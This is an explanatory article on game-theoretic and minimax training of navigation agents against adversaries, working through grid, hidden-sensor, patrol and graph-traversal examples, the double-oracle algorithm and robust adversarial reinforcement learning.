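# Game-theoretic training of navigation agents against adversaries, from grid mazes to simulated driving

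## What can an adversary change, and what does it mean to defend against it?

A navigation agent is a program that steers a robot, a vehicle or a simulated figure through a space towards a goal. Engineers can write its rules by hand or let it learn them through reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to favour the actions that earned more. Agents trained this way often do well in their training surroundings and badly when those surroundings change. The problem is worse when an adversary makes the changes on purpose, for instance by blocking a corridor or feeding the camera a false picture.

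One defence is game-theoretic training, in which researchers treat the agent and its opponent as players in a game and train the agent towards an equilibrium, where its worst-case performance is as good as possible. The opponent during training is the *adversary*. An opponent that the agent meets after training is an *attacker*, which may behave quite differently from the adversary.

### An agent on a grid

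A small grid of seven rows and seven columns can illustrate most of the ideas. The agent starts at the left edge of the third row, and the goal is at the right edge of the same row. A wall fills the middle column except for a north gap in the second row and a south gap in the sixth. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each step costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 50. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) used the same rewards in a set of small test environments from DeepMind. The route through the north gap takes 8 steps and earns 42 points, while the route through the south gap takes 12 steps and earns 38.

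The grid is a Markov decision process with a set of states $S$ (the cells), a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward $R(s, a, s')$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent picks its actions using a *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and values below 1 give later rewards less weight. Work on route planning usually minimises costs instead, which are rewards with the sign flipped.

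An agent that knows $T$ can calculate its best route, but a learning agent does not know $T$, so it runs through the grid many times and estimates the return that follows each action in each cell. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network holds these estimates, or the policy itself, because real problems have too many states for a table. Real agents rarely see the whole state. A robot with a camera has to act on observations, so the model becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process.

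### What the opponent controls

The survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) describes research on attacks against navigation agents as still relatively limited, and there is no agreed way to classify these attacks. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide them into attacks on states, actions, models and rewards. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, classify them by which element of a single step the opponent disturbs. For navigation, it helps to use a plainer division, based on whether the opponent controls the map, the agent's motion, its observations, or other things that move. The *attack set* is everything the opponent may change in a given model.

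An attacker with control of the map can put a wall in the north gap or raise the cost of crossing the cell there. *Adversarial Planning* (Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) tested the wall attack on D* Lite, a path-finding algorithm that repairs its route when the map changes. Removing a single action, which in a maze meant adding one wall, raised the cost of the plan in 66.9% of instances. The attacker added its wall to a 15-by-15-cell maze while the agent was already under way. It chose the spot by looking for small patterns of walls that had proved damaging in 500 random practice mazes.

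The 66.9% includes mazes that the wall made impossible to solve, and it applies to the best-informed attacker, who knew the agent's next cell and the distance estimate that guided its search. With two walls the figure rose to 82.65%. Detours were short, averaging 2.48 steps for one wall and 4.62 for up to two. With one wall, an attacker who had to guess the next cell succeeded in 57.53% of mazes. One who also did not know the distance estimate succeeded in 60.41%, though another passage of the paper gives 56.52%. Hiding the planner's details therefore gave little protection, probably because an agent with four possible moves is easy to predict. D* Lite does not learn, and Vie and colleagues left defences to future work, so their experiment shows how fragile ordinary route-finding is but does not test a remedy.

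An adversary can change a route's estimated travel time without blocking the route. The artist Simon Weckert carried 99 phones along an empty street, which led mapping software to infer a traffic jam and send drivers around it. In *EnvTrap* (2026), the attacker may rearrange objects already in a home, hospital or warehouse before the robot starts work, but may not add objects, change the instruction, or tamper with the sensors or the model. The attack succeeds if an instruction that ended safely in the old layout ends in a hazard in the new one. Success rates under this criterion are not interchangeable with those for attacks that aim to lengthen the route.

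Slipping is the simplest example of how an adversary can interfere with the agent's motion. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a corridor in which each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The same slip on the grid would lengthen the 8-step route to 10 steps on average. An opponent who could lower the probability to 0.5 would lengthen it to 16, and the return would fall from 42 to 34. Schott and colleagues give a practical example, tampering with the commands that reach the actuators (the motors and valves) of an industrial control system. They put unintended differences in friction or mass between a simulator and a real robot in the same category.

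An attack on observations changes what the robot perceives, but not the robot or the map. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) studies robots that estimate their position by recognising places in camera images. The attacker manipulates the images to make the estimate wrong. In the study's scenario, the chance of an attack is 10% at the "safe" speed and 70% at the other, and which speed is safe changes along the path without the robot's knowledge. The robot defends itself by detecting attacks and driving at whichever speed drew fewer of them. A false observation does harm only if it changes what the policy does, as Schott and colleagues note, whereas a disturbance to motion changes the robot's position directly and so affects everything that follows.

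Some attacks are hard to classify as changes to the map or to the observation. A printed pattern stuck to a wall is a physical object, but it works by making the camera's software misread the scene. *AdvNav* (2026), on agents that follow spoken-style directions such as "turn left at the sofa", classifies such patches as changes to the scene and has a separate class for changes to the agent's view. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) distinguishes attacks in which the sensor correctly reads something that is really there from attacks that alter the signal itself.

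The last group is other moving agents. On the grid, this would be a second robot that can block a gap. On the road, cars can exchange messages about their position, their motion and hazards ahead, and Vie and colleagues describe how a car that sends false messages can change which manoeuvres other cars consider available. Unlike a wall, another vehicle can respond to the agent at every step. It usually also has its own destination, which affects what kind of game the two are playing.

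### Who moves first, and who can see what

Suppose the attacker may close exactly one gap, and the agent finds out only when it stands next to it. An agent that walks to a closed gap and turns back needs 14 steps in total, whichever gap it tried first, and earns 36. Its returns are then:

| | Attacker closes the north gap | Attacker closes the south gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agent heads north | 36 | 42 |
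| Agent heads south | 38 | 36 |

The order of moves alone changes the score the agent can guarantee by 2 points. The agent gets 36 whatever route it planned if the attacker knows the route before closing a gap, but at least 38 if the agent knows which gap is closed before it sets off.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. The leader commits first, and the follower sees that choice and responds. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that the leader can work backwards from the follower's best response to each possible move. The order depends on what each player knows when deciding. In *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (2020), the follower is the player whose decision can depend on the leader's. So an attacker who studies a robot's software and then blocks a door is the follower, even though the door closes before the robot moves.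 *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) bases its training method on this leader-follower structure.

Adversaries also differ in what information they can use. *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (2024) distinguishes random conditions from two kinds of adversary. A non-adaptive adversary fixes all its choices before the first round, possibly knowing the learner's algorithm, while an adaptive one makes a new choice each round and can use the results so far. During training, researchers can give the adversary more information than any real attacker would have. For example, the general model in Schott and colleagues lets it see the true state, the agent's observation and the action the agent has just chosen.

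### Equilibrium and the minimax theorem

The agent's expected return is $u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ and the opponent's is $u_2(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss, so $u_2 = -u_1$. In a *general-sum game*, the sum $u_1 + u_2$ can vary with what the players do. The attacker who closes gaps only to lower the agent's return is playing a zero-sum game. If the opponent is instead a second delivery robot heading for the same gap, the game is general-sum, because a collision lowers both returns.

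A *mixed strategy* $\pi_i$ is a probability distribution from which player $i$ draws its action, and $\Delta(A_i)$ is the set of all such distributions over the player's actions $A_i$. A *best response* is a strategy that maximizes a player's payoff against a fixed opponent, so for player 1 it satisfies $\pi_1 \in \arg\max_{\pi} u_1(\pi, \pi_2)$. For example, the attacker's best response to an agent that always heads north is to close the north gap. A *Nash equilibrium* $\pi^*$ assigns each player a strategy such that no player can gain by changing only its own. Formally, $u_i(\pi^*) \ge u_i(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i})$ for every player $i$ and every alternative $\pi_i$, where $\pi^*_{-i}$ denotes the other players' strategies.

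With fixed choices, one side would always want to switch, so the game has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. If the agent heads north one time in four, it earns 37.5 on average whichever gap the attacker closes. If the attacker closes the north gap three times in four, the agent averages 37.5 whichever way it goes. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, and 37.5 is the *value* of the game, $v = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$.

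John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this type has such a value. For a payoff table $M$ and probability distributions $x$ and $y$ over its rows and columns, his minimax theorem is

$$\max_x \min_y x^\top M y = \min_y \max_x x^\top M y.$$

On the left side the agent commits to its probabilities first, and on the right side the attacker does. With fixed routes the two sides were 36 and 38. When both players can randomize, both sides equal 37.5 and the order no longer matters. The theorem requires two players, exactly opposed interests and finitely many actions. The random draw must also stay hidden, because an attacker who waits to see the agent set off north before closing the gap still holds the agent to 36.

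Later versions allow a continuous range of choices, provided that the sets of choices are compact and convex and the payoff is continuous, concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's. The equality can fail if the payoff is not concave and convex in this way. Suppose the maximiser picks $x$ between 0 and 1 to maximise $(x-y)^2$, and the minimiser picks $y$ in the same range to minimise it. If the maximiser moves first, the minimiser copies $x$ and the payoff is 0. If the minimiser moves first, the best choice is $y = 1/2$ and the payoff is 1/4. A policy's return is not in general concave in the weights of its neural network, so the theorem does not guarantee that adjusting weights will find an equilibrium.

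*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short of the game's value $v$ when its opponent responds as well as possible: $\epsilon(\pi_1) = v - \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Always heading north has an exploitability of 37.5 − 36 = 1.5. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it equivalently as the opponent's best-response payoff minus its equilibrium payoff. In large games nobody can compute the best response exactly. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) searches for it with reinforcement learning, which is possible because the opponent faces an ordinary single-agent problem once the agent's policy is fixed. If that search misses the best response, the policy will look safer than it is.

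The table treats a whole journey as one choice. A *Markov game* spreads the contest over a sequence of states, each depending on the last state and on both players' actions: $T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$, with a reward $R_i(s, a_1, a_2)$ for each player. Garrido-Merchán connects this to a single-agent model, the robust Markov decision process, in which the agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ and plans for the worst of them:

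$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

This is the equation of a zero-sum Markov game in which the opponent picks the transition. The standard theory assumes that the opponent can choose separately for every state and action. A limit such as "one closed gap in total" breaks that assumption, unless the state also records what the opponent has already used.

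### Three aims that people confuse

Authors use "robust" to mean different things. It can mean that a policy has a high average return under normal conditions. Suppose the north gap closes by accident one day in ten and the south gap never does. Always heading north then averages 41.4 points, against 38 for always heading south, so an agent trained to maximize average return should keep heading north.

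They may instead mean that the agent copes with places it has never seen. If a builder moves both gaps to other rows, a memorised route runs into the wall, however well the agent mixed its two routes before. Leike and colleagues test for this by training an agent on one map with a lava lake, then testing it on another where the bridge has shifted by one cell. The test involves no adversary. A common remedy is *domain randomisation*, which means training in environments with randomly varied properties, such as friction, mass or sensor noise. Success in new environments without further training is called *zero-shot transfer*. Domain randomisation prepares an agent for the range of variation its designers thought to include, but it still optimises average performance over that range.

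Game-theoretic training aims to make an agent perform well even in the worst case against an opponent who adapts. Another task in the same suite places the agent in a room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. A "foe" predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to open, so the agent has to randomise. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018) reports that standard Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action as if the environment contained no other agent with its own goals, falls short of the best result on this task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits both tasks for agents built on language models.

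These aims can favor different actions even in a single decision. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of an agent choosing between two actions that each yield either 10 or 0. The first yields 10 with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, the second with a probability of exactly 0.7. The first action has the higher expected value at the midpoint estimate of 0.75 (7.5 against 7) but the lower one in the worst case (6 against 7). More data about the average would not resolve this conflict, because one criterion ranks actions by their average outcome and the other by their worst case.

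Defending against an attacker in the game-theoretic sense therefore means choosing the policy with the highest return against the most damaging opponent in a stated attack set. This defense lowers the return when there is no attack. With both gaps open, the agent that heads north one time in four averages 39 points, 3 fewer than one that always takes the short route. The loss also depends on how much the attack set allows. Schott and colleagues warn that with an extremely large set, the trained policy gives every action equal probability. On the grid, an attacker who may close both gaps leaves every policy with the same worst case, so the agent learns nothing from training against it.

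## Why can a random choice of route be safer than the best single route?

On the grid with two gaps, an agent that mixed its routes could guarantee a better average than one that always took the same route. A smaller example makes the reason easier to see.

A robot can reach its goal by a short route that costs 4 or a long route that costs 6. An opponent has one hidden camera and points it at one of the two routes. Crossing the camera's view costs the robot another 10. The robot does not know where the camera points, and the opponent does not know which way the robot will go. The robot's total costs are:

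| | Opponent watches the short route | Opponent watches the long route |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes the short route | 14 | 4 |
| Robot takes the long route | 6 | 16 |

A robot that always takes the short route has a loss of 14 once the opponent has learned its habit, and one that always takes the long route has a loss of 16. The lowest loss the robot can guarantee with a single route is therefore 14.

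If the robot tosses a fair coin before each trip to choose its route, its routes cost 5 on average. The camera catches the robot half the time whichever route the opponent watches, which adds another 5 and brings the average cost to 10. No other strategy guarantees the robot a lower average cost. If the opponent watches the short route with probability $q$, the short route costs $4 + 10q$ on average and the long one $16 - 10q$. At $q = 0.6$ both cost 10, so the robot's average cost is 10 however it chooses its route, and 10 is the value of the game.

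The robot must use both routes equally often, even though one is shorter. Its probabilities have to make both camera positions equally good for the opponent, and a catch adds 10 on either route. The difference in length affects the opponent's mix instead. Suppose the robot takes the short route 75% of the time. An opponent who watches that route then raises the robot's average cost to $0.75 \times 14 + 0.25 \times 6 = 12$. With costs, exploitability is the worst-case cost minus the value, so this mix has an exploitability of 2, compared with 4 for always taking the short route.

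The guarantee of 10 is an average over many trips. On any one trip, the figure can reach 16 for the coin-tossing robot, but never for a robot that always takes the short route. Randomising is therefore unsuitable for an operator who cannot accept more than 14 on any trip.

### A robot crossing a watched hall

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) solved the same problem for a whole building in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. A robot has to cross a mapped hall while an opponent places hidden sensors, such as cameras or stationary robots. The robot's planner is given the area that a sensor would cover from each possible placement, but the robot cannot detect the sensors on its way. The map showed Rangos Hall at Carnegie Mellon University, with overturned tables and boxes as obstacles, and the plans were for a project in which robots played laser tag. In the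 paper's illustrated example, the robot may finish at any of three goals, and the opponent puts one sensor at one of four locations, facing one of eight directions, which makes 32 possible placements.

The planner divides the hall into square cells, and the robot can move in 16 compass directions. The planner penalises each move by the distance travelled and adds a further penalty for a cell that a sensor can see, from 20 next to the sensor down to 10 at the edge of its range. The larger the sensor penalty is relative to the distance penalty, the longer a detour the robot will accept to stay out of sight.

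The matrix for this game has one row for each deterministic policy, which here amounts to a path, and one column for each sensor placement. Placement $j$ has a cost vector $c_j$, which lists the cost of every action in every cell. A hall with thousands of cells has far too many paths for anyone to write the matrix out.

McMahan and colleagues avoid listing paths by working with visit frequencies. The frequency $f(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the robot takes action $a$ in cell $s$ before it reaches a goal. If the opponent uses placement $j$, the expected cost of the trip is the sum of $f(s,a)\,c_j(s,a)$ over all cells and actions, or $c_j^\top f$ for short. A robot that chooses at random between two paths has frequencies that are the weighted average of theirs, so the cost remains a simple linear function of $f$ even for mixed strategies. The best mixed strategy solves

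$$\min_{f,\,z}\; z \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_j^\top f \le z \;\text{ for every placement } j, \qquad f \ge 0,$$

$$\sum_a f(s',a) = \mu(s') + \sum_{s,a} T(s' \mid s,a)\, f(s,a) \;\text{ for every cell } s' \text{ except the goals.}$$

The number $z$ is the robot's average cost under the worst placement. The second line requires the robot to leave each cell as often as it enters it, with $\mu(s')$ equal to 1 at the start cell and 0 elsewhere. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. The two-route example has only two frequencies, $f_S$ and $f_L$, which sum to 1. The constraints are $14f_S + 6f_L \le z$ and $4f_S + 16f_L \le z$, and the smallest possible $z$ is 10, at $f_S = f_L = 1/2$. On the finest grid of the hall, the program has 972,704 variables, one for each pair of cell and action, which is large but manageable, unlike a list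 of all paths.

To turn the solution into a policy, the robot in each cell chooses each action with probability proportional to $f(s,a)$. Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, which here gives the opponent's best mix. In the laser-tag example, the opponent used four placements with probabilities 0.18, 0.42, 0.11 and 0.28, and others very rarely.

The dual also gives the expected remaining cost from each cell, which the robot could use to find the lowest-cost path. McMahan (2006) cautions in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability*, that this path is a best response to the opponent's mix, but that the two do not in general form an equilibrium. In the two-route example, when the opponent watches the short route 60% of the time, each route has an expected cost of 10 and is a best response, but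 a robot that always takes the same route risks a cost of 14 or 16.

### Adding strategies one at a time

Most of this problem is ordinary route planning, but a general-purpose solver doesn't exploit that. If the sensor placement were fixed, Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, would quickly find the best route. It would also work for a fixed mix of placements, because the planner can average their cost vectors first. McMahan and colleagues call a procedure that returns a best response this way an *oracle*, and they built two algorithms around it.

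The *single-oracle* algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an empty list of routes and any mix $q$ over the sensor placements, for example equal probabilities.
2. Find the robot's best route against $q$. If the list already contains it, stop. Otherwise add it.
3. Solve the smaller game in which the robot may use only the listed routes and the opponent may use every placement. Take the opponent's best mix as the new $q$ and go back to step 2.

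Each pass narrows down the value of the full game. The route found in step 2 gives a lower bound on the robot's cost, because no other route costs less against $q$. Step 3 gives an upper bound, because a robot with fewer routes to choose from cannot do better than one with all of them.

In the two-route example, the algorithm starts with the opponent equally likely to watch either route. The short route then costs 9 and the long one 11, so the algorithm adds the short route to its list and sets the lower bound to 9. With only that route on the list, the opponent always watches it, and the upper bound is 14. The robot's best response is now the long route, at a cost of 6. This is a weaker lower bound, so the algorithm keeps 9 and adds the long route to the list. The opponent's best mix is then to watch the short route 60% of the time and the long route 40%. The robot's best response to this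 mix costs 10, and the bounds meet.

This algorithm still has to store a cost vector for every placement. If the opponent can put two sensors in any of 100 locations, there are 4,950 pairs. The *double-oracle* algorithm avoids storing them all by growing a list for each side. It starts with one arbitrary route and one arbitrary placement, then repeats four steps:

1. Solve the small game between the listed routes and the listed placements. This gives a mix $p$ for the robot and a mix $q$ for the opponent.
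2. Find the robot's best route against $q$ among all possible routes. Its cost is a lower bound $v_\ell$ on the value of the full game.
3. Find the placement that does the most damage against $p$ among all possible placements. The resulting cost is an upper bound $v_u$.
4. Add both to the lists, and stop once $v_u - v_\ell$ is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

Starting from the short route and a camera on the long one, the algorithm runs for three rounds:

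| Round | Listed routes | Listed camera positions | Value of the small game | $v_\ell$ | $v_u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | long | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | short | long, short | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | short, long | long, short | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The value of the small game rises from 4 to 14 and then falls to 10, so it is a poor estimate of the full game's value. The bounds are reliable because each comes from a best response chosen from every available strategy. They also make it safe to stop early, since the exploitability of the current mix $p$ is at most $v_u - v_\ell$.

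The method must converge. There are finitely many routes and placements, so eventually a round must add no new ones. Write $V(p,q)$ for the average cost when the players use the mixes $p$ and $q$. In that last round, the robot's best response to $q$ was already on its list, and $p$ was already optimal among the listed routes, so $v_\ell = V(p,q)$. By the same reasoning for the opponent, $v_u = V(p,q)$. Call this common value $v$. No route costs less than $v$ against $q$, so every strategy the robot could use has a worst case of at least $v$. No placement costs more than $v$ against $p$, so the worst case of $p$ is exactly $v$. The robot therefore cannot improve its worst case, and the same argument with the roles reversed shows that the opponent cannot improve its own.

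### What the experiments measured

McMahan and colleagues timed the double-oracle algorithm against CPLEX, a commercial solver, working directly on the linear program. They used a 1 GHz Pentium III computer with 512 MB of memory and averaged five runs. All the problems used the map of the hall, with cells between 10 and 50 cm across:

| Grid (cells) | Sensor placements | Direct linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
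|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 16 | not attempted | 39.8 s | 17 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not attempted | 41.1 s | 15 |

The most striking comparison, 18.3 seconds against 8,713, exaggerates the double-oracle algorithm's advantage because CPLEX was slowed by low memory on the three middle problems. The coarsest grid probably gives a fairer comparison. There, the double-oracle algorithm was about 30 times faster with 32 placements and about 12 times faster with 328. Its times also leave out the overhead of calling CPLEX to solve the small games. It was faster than the single-oracle algorithm on every problem, with the largest margins where there were many placements. Finding the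 robot's routes took at least 90% of the running time.

These figures measure how quickly a computer finds the equilibrium, not how often anyone spotted a robot. If the model is right, the equilibrium guarantees that the robot's average cost will not exceed the value of the game under any listed placement. A slower solver would give the same guarantee, provided it finished.

A mix that is optimal against one attack set can be worse than a fixed route against a larger one, so the correct attack set must be known in advance. In this version, it must also be finite. In the two-route example, an opponent with a second camera could watch both routes at once. The coin-tossing robot's average loss would then be 15, compared with 14 for a robot that always took the short route.

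The other main restriction is that the robot cannot see the costs the opponent has chosen. If it could, the sensor placement would become a hidden state that the robot learns about as it moves, making the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, which is much harder to solve. The restriction does no harm when sensors are undetectable, or when the robot has already lost by the time it detects one. Otherwise the computed policy misses opportunities, such as looking down a corridor to check for a camera before entering.

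Because the robot cannot react, it makes no difference on average whether the opponent randomly picks one placement for the whole trip or a new one at every step. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a guard with several cameras and a single monitor, who should choose at random which camera to view at each moment.

McMahan's thesis loosens the first restriction by allowing any convex set of cost vectors, even an infinite one. It also covers a moving sensor. The robot and the sensor each follow a policy in their own Markov decision process, with visit frequencies $x$ and $y$. The cost of being seen is $x^\top G y$, where the matrix $G$ records which positions are visible from which others. Neither player can react to the other during the run. The thesis also describes games in which the players can make a limited number of observations, without the full difficulty of a partially observable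 problem.

### Opponents with their own aims

A robber on the road wants the traveller's money and does not care how far the traveller has to walk. The game between them is not zero-sum, because part of the traveller's cost does not benefit the robber. *Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games* (Horčík, Torralba and colleagues, 2022) showed that the equilibrium calculation still works for such games. In the paper's games, one player chooses a plan and the other chooses how much extra its actions will cost. The planner incurs the base cost plus the extra cost, and the opponent gains only the extra. The paper calls these games "almost zero-sum", because the sum of the two payoffs depends only on the planner's choice. The opponent cannot change the base cost, so its best responses would be the same if it gained that cost too. The equilibria are therefore the same as in the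 zero-sum game where the opponent gains the planner's full cost.

In their small example, three roads cost 1, 5 and 53, and a robber waits on one of the first two and takes 100 from anyone who passes. The traveller can guarantee an average cost of 53 by tossing a coin between the first two roads. The robber's best mix is to wait on the first road 52% of the time. Always taking the third road also costs 53, so if that road were cheaper, the traveller should take it every time. Randomising helps only when every safe route costs more than the average the traveller can guarantee by randomising.

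The method handles plans as well as routes. In one example, a ranger patrols a park of nine locations with at most seven moves per day, while a poacher sets a snare at one location. If the penalty for any missed snare is 10,000, the ranger's best strategy is to choose evenly between two circuits that together cover the park, which saves half the animals on average. In a second version, a snare catches an animal 70% of the time at one location and 30% elsewhere. The ranger then mixes four circuits with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.17. The poacher uses the richest location only 13% of the time, because the ranger visits it so often. The ranger can announce these probabilities without helping the poacher, as long as the day's circuit remains secret.

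Horčík and colleagues found these equilibria with the double-oracle algorithm, using a general-purpose planner as the oracle for the first player. With a limit of 30 minutes per task and their best planner configuration, the algorithm solved 85 of 90 patrol tasks, taking 18 rounds on average and 60 at most. It also solved 13 of the 14 delivery tasks for which the planner could find at least one plan, but only 3 of 12 tasks about processing data on a network of servers. The planner used most of the computing time, and it slowed down as the algorithm approached equilibrium, because mixing many cost functions makes the planning problem more irregular. The method is therefore practical roughly when the planning problem is easy enough to solve many times.

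### Robots that see the changes

In *Multi-Robot Coordination Induced in an Adversarial Graph-Traversal Game* (Berneburg, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the opponent acts while the robots are moving, and the robots can see what it has done. The map is a network of places joined by edges, each with a cost. The opponent switches among cost settings from a known list, for instance by destroying a bridge or blocking a road with trees. It has a limited supply of switches, which the paper calls ammo. At each step, the robots incur the current cost of the edges they take, while the opponent chooses the costs for the next step.

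This is a Markov game, whose state consists of the robots' positions, the current costs and the opponent's remaining switches. Berneburg and colleagues solve it by value iteration. In each state $s$ they set up a table with one entry for each pair of actions, equal to

$$C(s, a_{\text{robots}}) + \gamma V(s'),$$

where $C$ is the immediate cost and $V(s')$ is the current estimate of the value of the next state. They solve every table as a small matrix game, use the results to update $V$, and repeat until the estimates settle. The discount factor $\gamma$ needs some care. If it is too low, delayed costs count for so little that the robots may prefer never to arrive. They prove that the robots reach the goal with probability 1 if $\gamma \ge 1 - C_{\min}/d_{\max}$. Here $C_{\min}$ is the lowest possible cost of a step before the goal, and $d_{\max}$ is the greatest distance to the goal when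 every edge has its highest cost.

Randomising still helps when the robots can see, because they do not know the opponent's next move. In one example, a robot stands at a fork where the next edge currently carries a high penalty. At equilibrium, it waits half the time and takes each branch a quarter of the time.

A team can also gain by splitting up. In another example, a lone robot has a total cost of 20, because the opponent always has time to give its last edge a high cost. Two robots average 13 each by taking different branches, so that only one of them meets the high-cost edge. The robot on the shorter branch waits for the other before crossing. If it went ahead, the opponent could switch the costs between the two crossings so that both robots met the high cost.

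Berneburg and colleagues also compared strategies on random networks, generating 100 for each starting size from 4 to 8 places. The equilibrium policy had a lower cost than a cautious rule based on the highest cost of every later edge, and the cautious rule did better than a naive one based on the lowest cost of every edge. After about four switches, additional ones no longer helped the opponent.

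These networks are tiny compared with the hall, which had more than 60,000 cells at its finest resolution. The number of states multiplies with each robot, so four robots on ten places can stand in 10,000 arrangements, though treating the robots as interchangeable reduces this. Berneburg and colleagues also assume that the robots immediately see every change on the map. They call this a strong assumption and leave robots that notice only nearby changes to future work.

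### How slow the double-oracle algorithm can be

The convergence proof guarantees that the double-oracle algorithm will finish, but only because it would eventually list every strategy. McMahan had already acknowledged in his thesis that the single-oracle algorithm could take exponentially long in the worst case. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, constructed games in which the double-oracle algorithm also takes exponentially long.

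In the clearest of these games, two players each name a whole number below some limit. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one, and equal numbers score nothing. At the only equilibrium, both players name the highest number allowed. If the highest number on the algorithm's lists is 7, the best response is 8, because it wins 2 points against 7. The highest number on the lists therefore rises by at most one per round. The players can name their numbers one binary digit at a time, so a game with 20 digits needs only a few dozen states but contains more than a million numbers. From a random start, the expected number of rounds grows in proportion to how many numbers the players can choose from. Finding an approximate equilibrium takes as long, up to a constant factor.

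There are no ties for the best response, so this result holds under any tie-breaking rule. It depends on the players being unable to see each other's digits. Zhang and Sandholm's comparable results for zero-sum games in which both players see everything assume that the algorithm breaks ties in the least helpful way.

None of these constructions resembles a navigation problem, and Zhang and Sandholm note that the algorithm usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds in practice. The hall took at most 47 rounds. The lower bounds mean that nobody can guarantee this speed in advance for a new problem. A user can still track $v_u$ and $v_\ell$ to see how far the current answer might be from equilibrium, although in a bad case the gap may stay wide for a very long time. For the hidden-sensor problem, the user can also fall back on the direct linear program, whose running time grows only polynomially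 with the size of the grid and the number of placements.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, trace the difficulty to how the algorithm chooses what to respond to. They prove that for any rule that picks the opponent's mix using only the payoffs of the small game, there is a game in which the algorithm either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. This can happen even when the equilibrium uses only a few strategies. In the same games, a rule with access to the payoffs of the full game needs at most two more rounds than the number of strategies in the equilibrium. That access is not feasible in large games, so they use a version of the algorithm with neural networks as its oracles, which estimates how exploitable the whole list would be after each possible addition.

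## How do learning agents approach an equilibrium in games too large to solve?

The methods above need exact best responses, which a route planner can compute when the map and costs are known. For a legged robot in a physics simulator or a car among other cars, the states are continuous, nobody can write out the full transition rule, and the policy is a neural network. Researchers therefore approximate the best response with reinforcement learning, holding one player's policy fixed while they train the other against it for a while.

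Training may stop short of the best response, which makes the double-oracle algorithm's bounds unreliable. In the two-route game, a robot that takes the short route 75% of the time has an exploitability of 2. An adversary whose training ended early might watch that route only 80% of the time. The robot's average cost would then be 11, and its exploitability would appear to be 1. If the robot's training produces a route that is not quite the cheapest, the other bound, $v_\ell$, is too high. Either error makes the policy look closer to equilibrium than it is.

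Neural networks are also hard to mix. A planner can store a mixed strategy as a list of routes with probabilities, but averaging the weights of two networks does not generally produce a policy that mixes their behaviour. A method that needs a mixture has to keep the old networks or train another one to imitate them. Each best response now requires a training run, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm found one in a fraction of a second.

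### Taking turns against a learning adversary

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats a mismatch between a simulator and the real world as an extra force on the robot. Higher friction, for example, resembles a force at the contact points against the direction of motion. The method, RARL, trains a second network, the adversary, to push the robot instead of listing every friction and mass it might meet. This is a form of *minimax training*, in which the adversary earns reward by lowering the agent's return.

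The two players form a zero-sum Markov game. At each step both see the same state and act at once. The designer decides where the adversary can push. In the simulated tasks, it could push a one-legged hopper on the foot, and a two-legged runner on the torso and both feet. Training then goes as follows:

1. Give both networks random weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run the simulator with both players acting, and use the recorded states, actions and rewards to improve the agent. Repeat this for a set number of updates.
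3. Hold the agent fixed and improve the adversary in the same way, using its own rewards.
4. Return to step 2.

Pinto and colleagues repeated this loop 500 times for four of their five tasks and 100 times for the easiest, balancing a pole on a cart. They chose it because solving the game exactly at every state takes time exponential in the number of actions. The procedure is meant to run until convergence, but the paper contains no proof that it converges. If both players get equal numbers of updates, RARL needs about twice as much simulation as training the agent alone.

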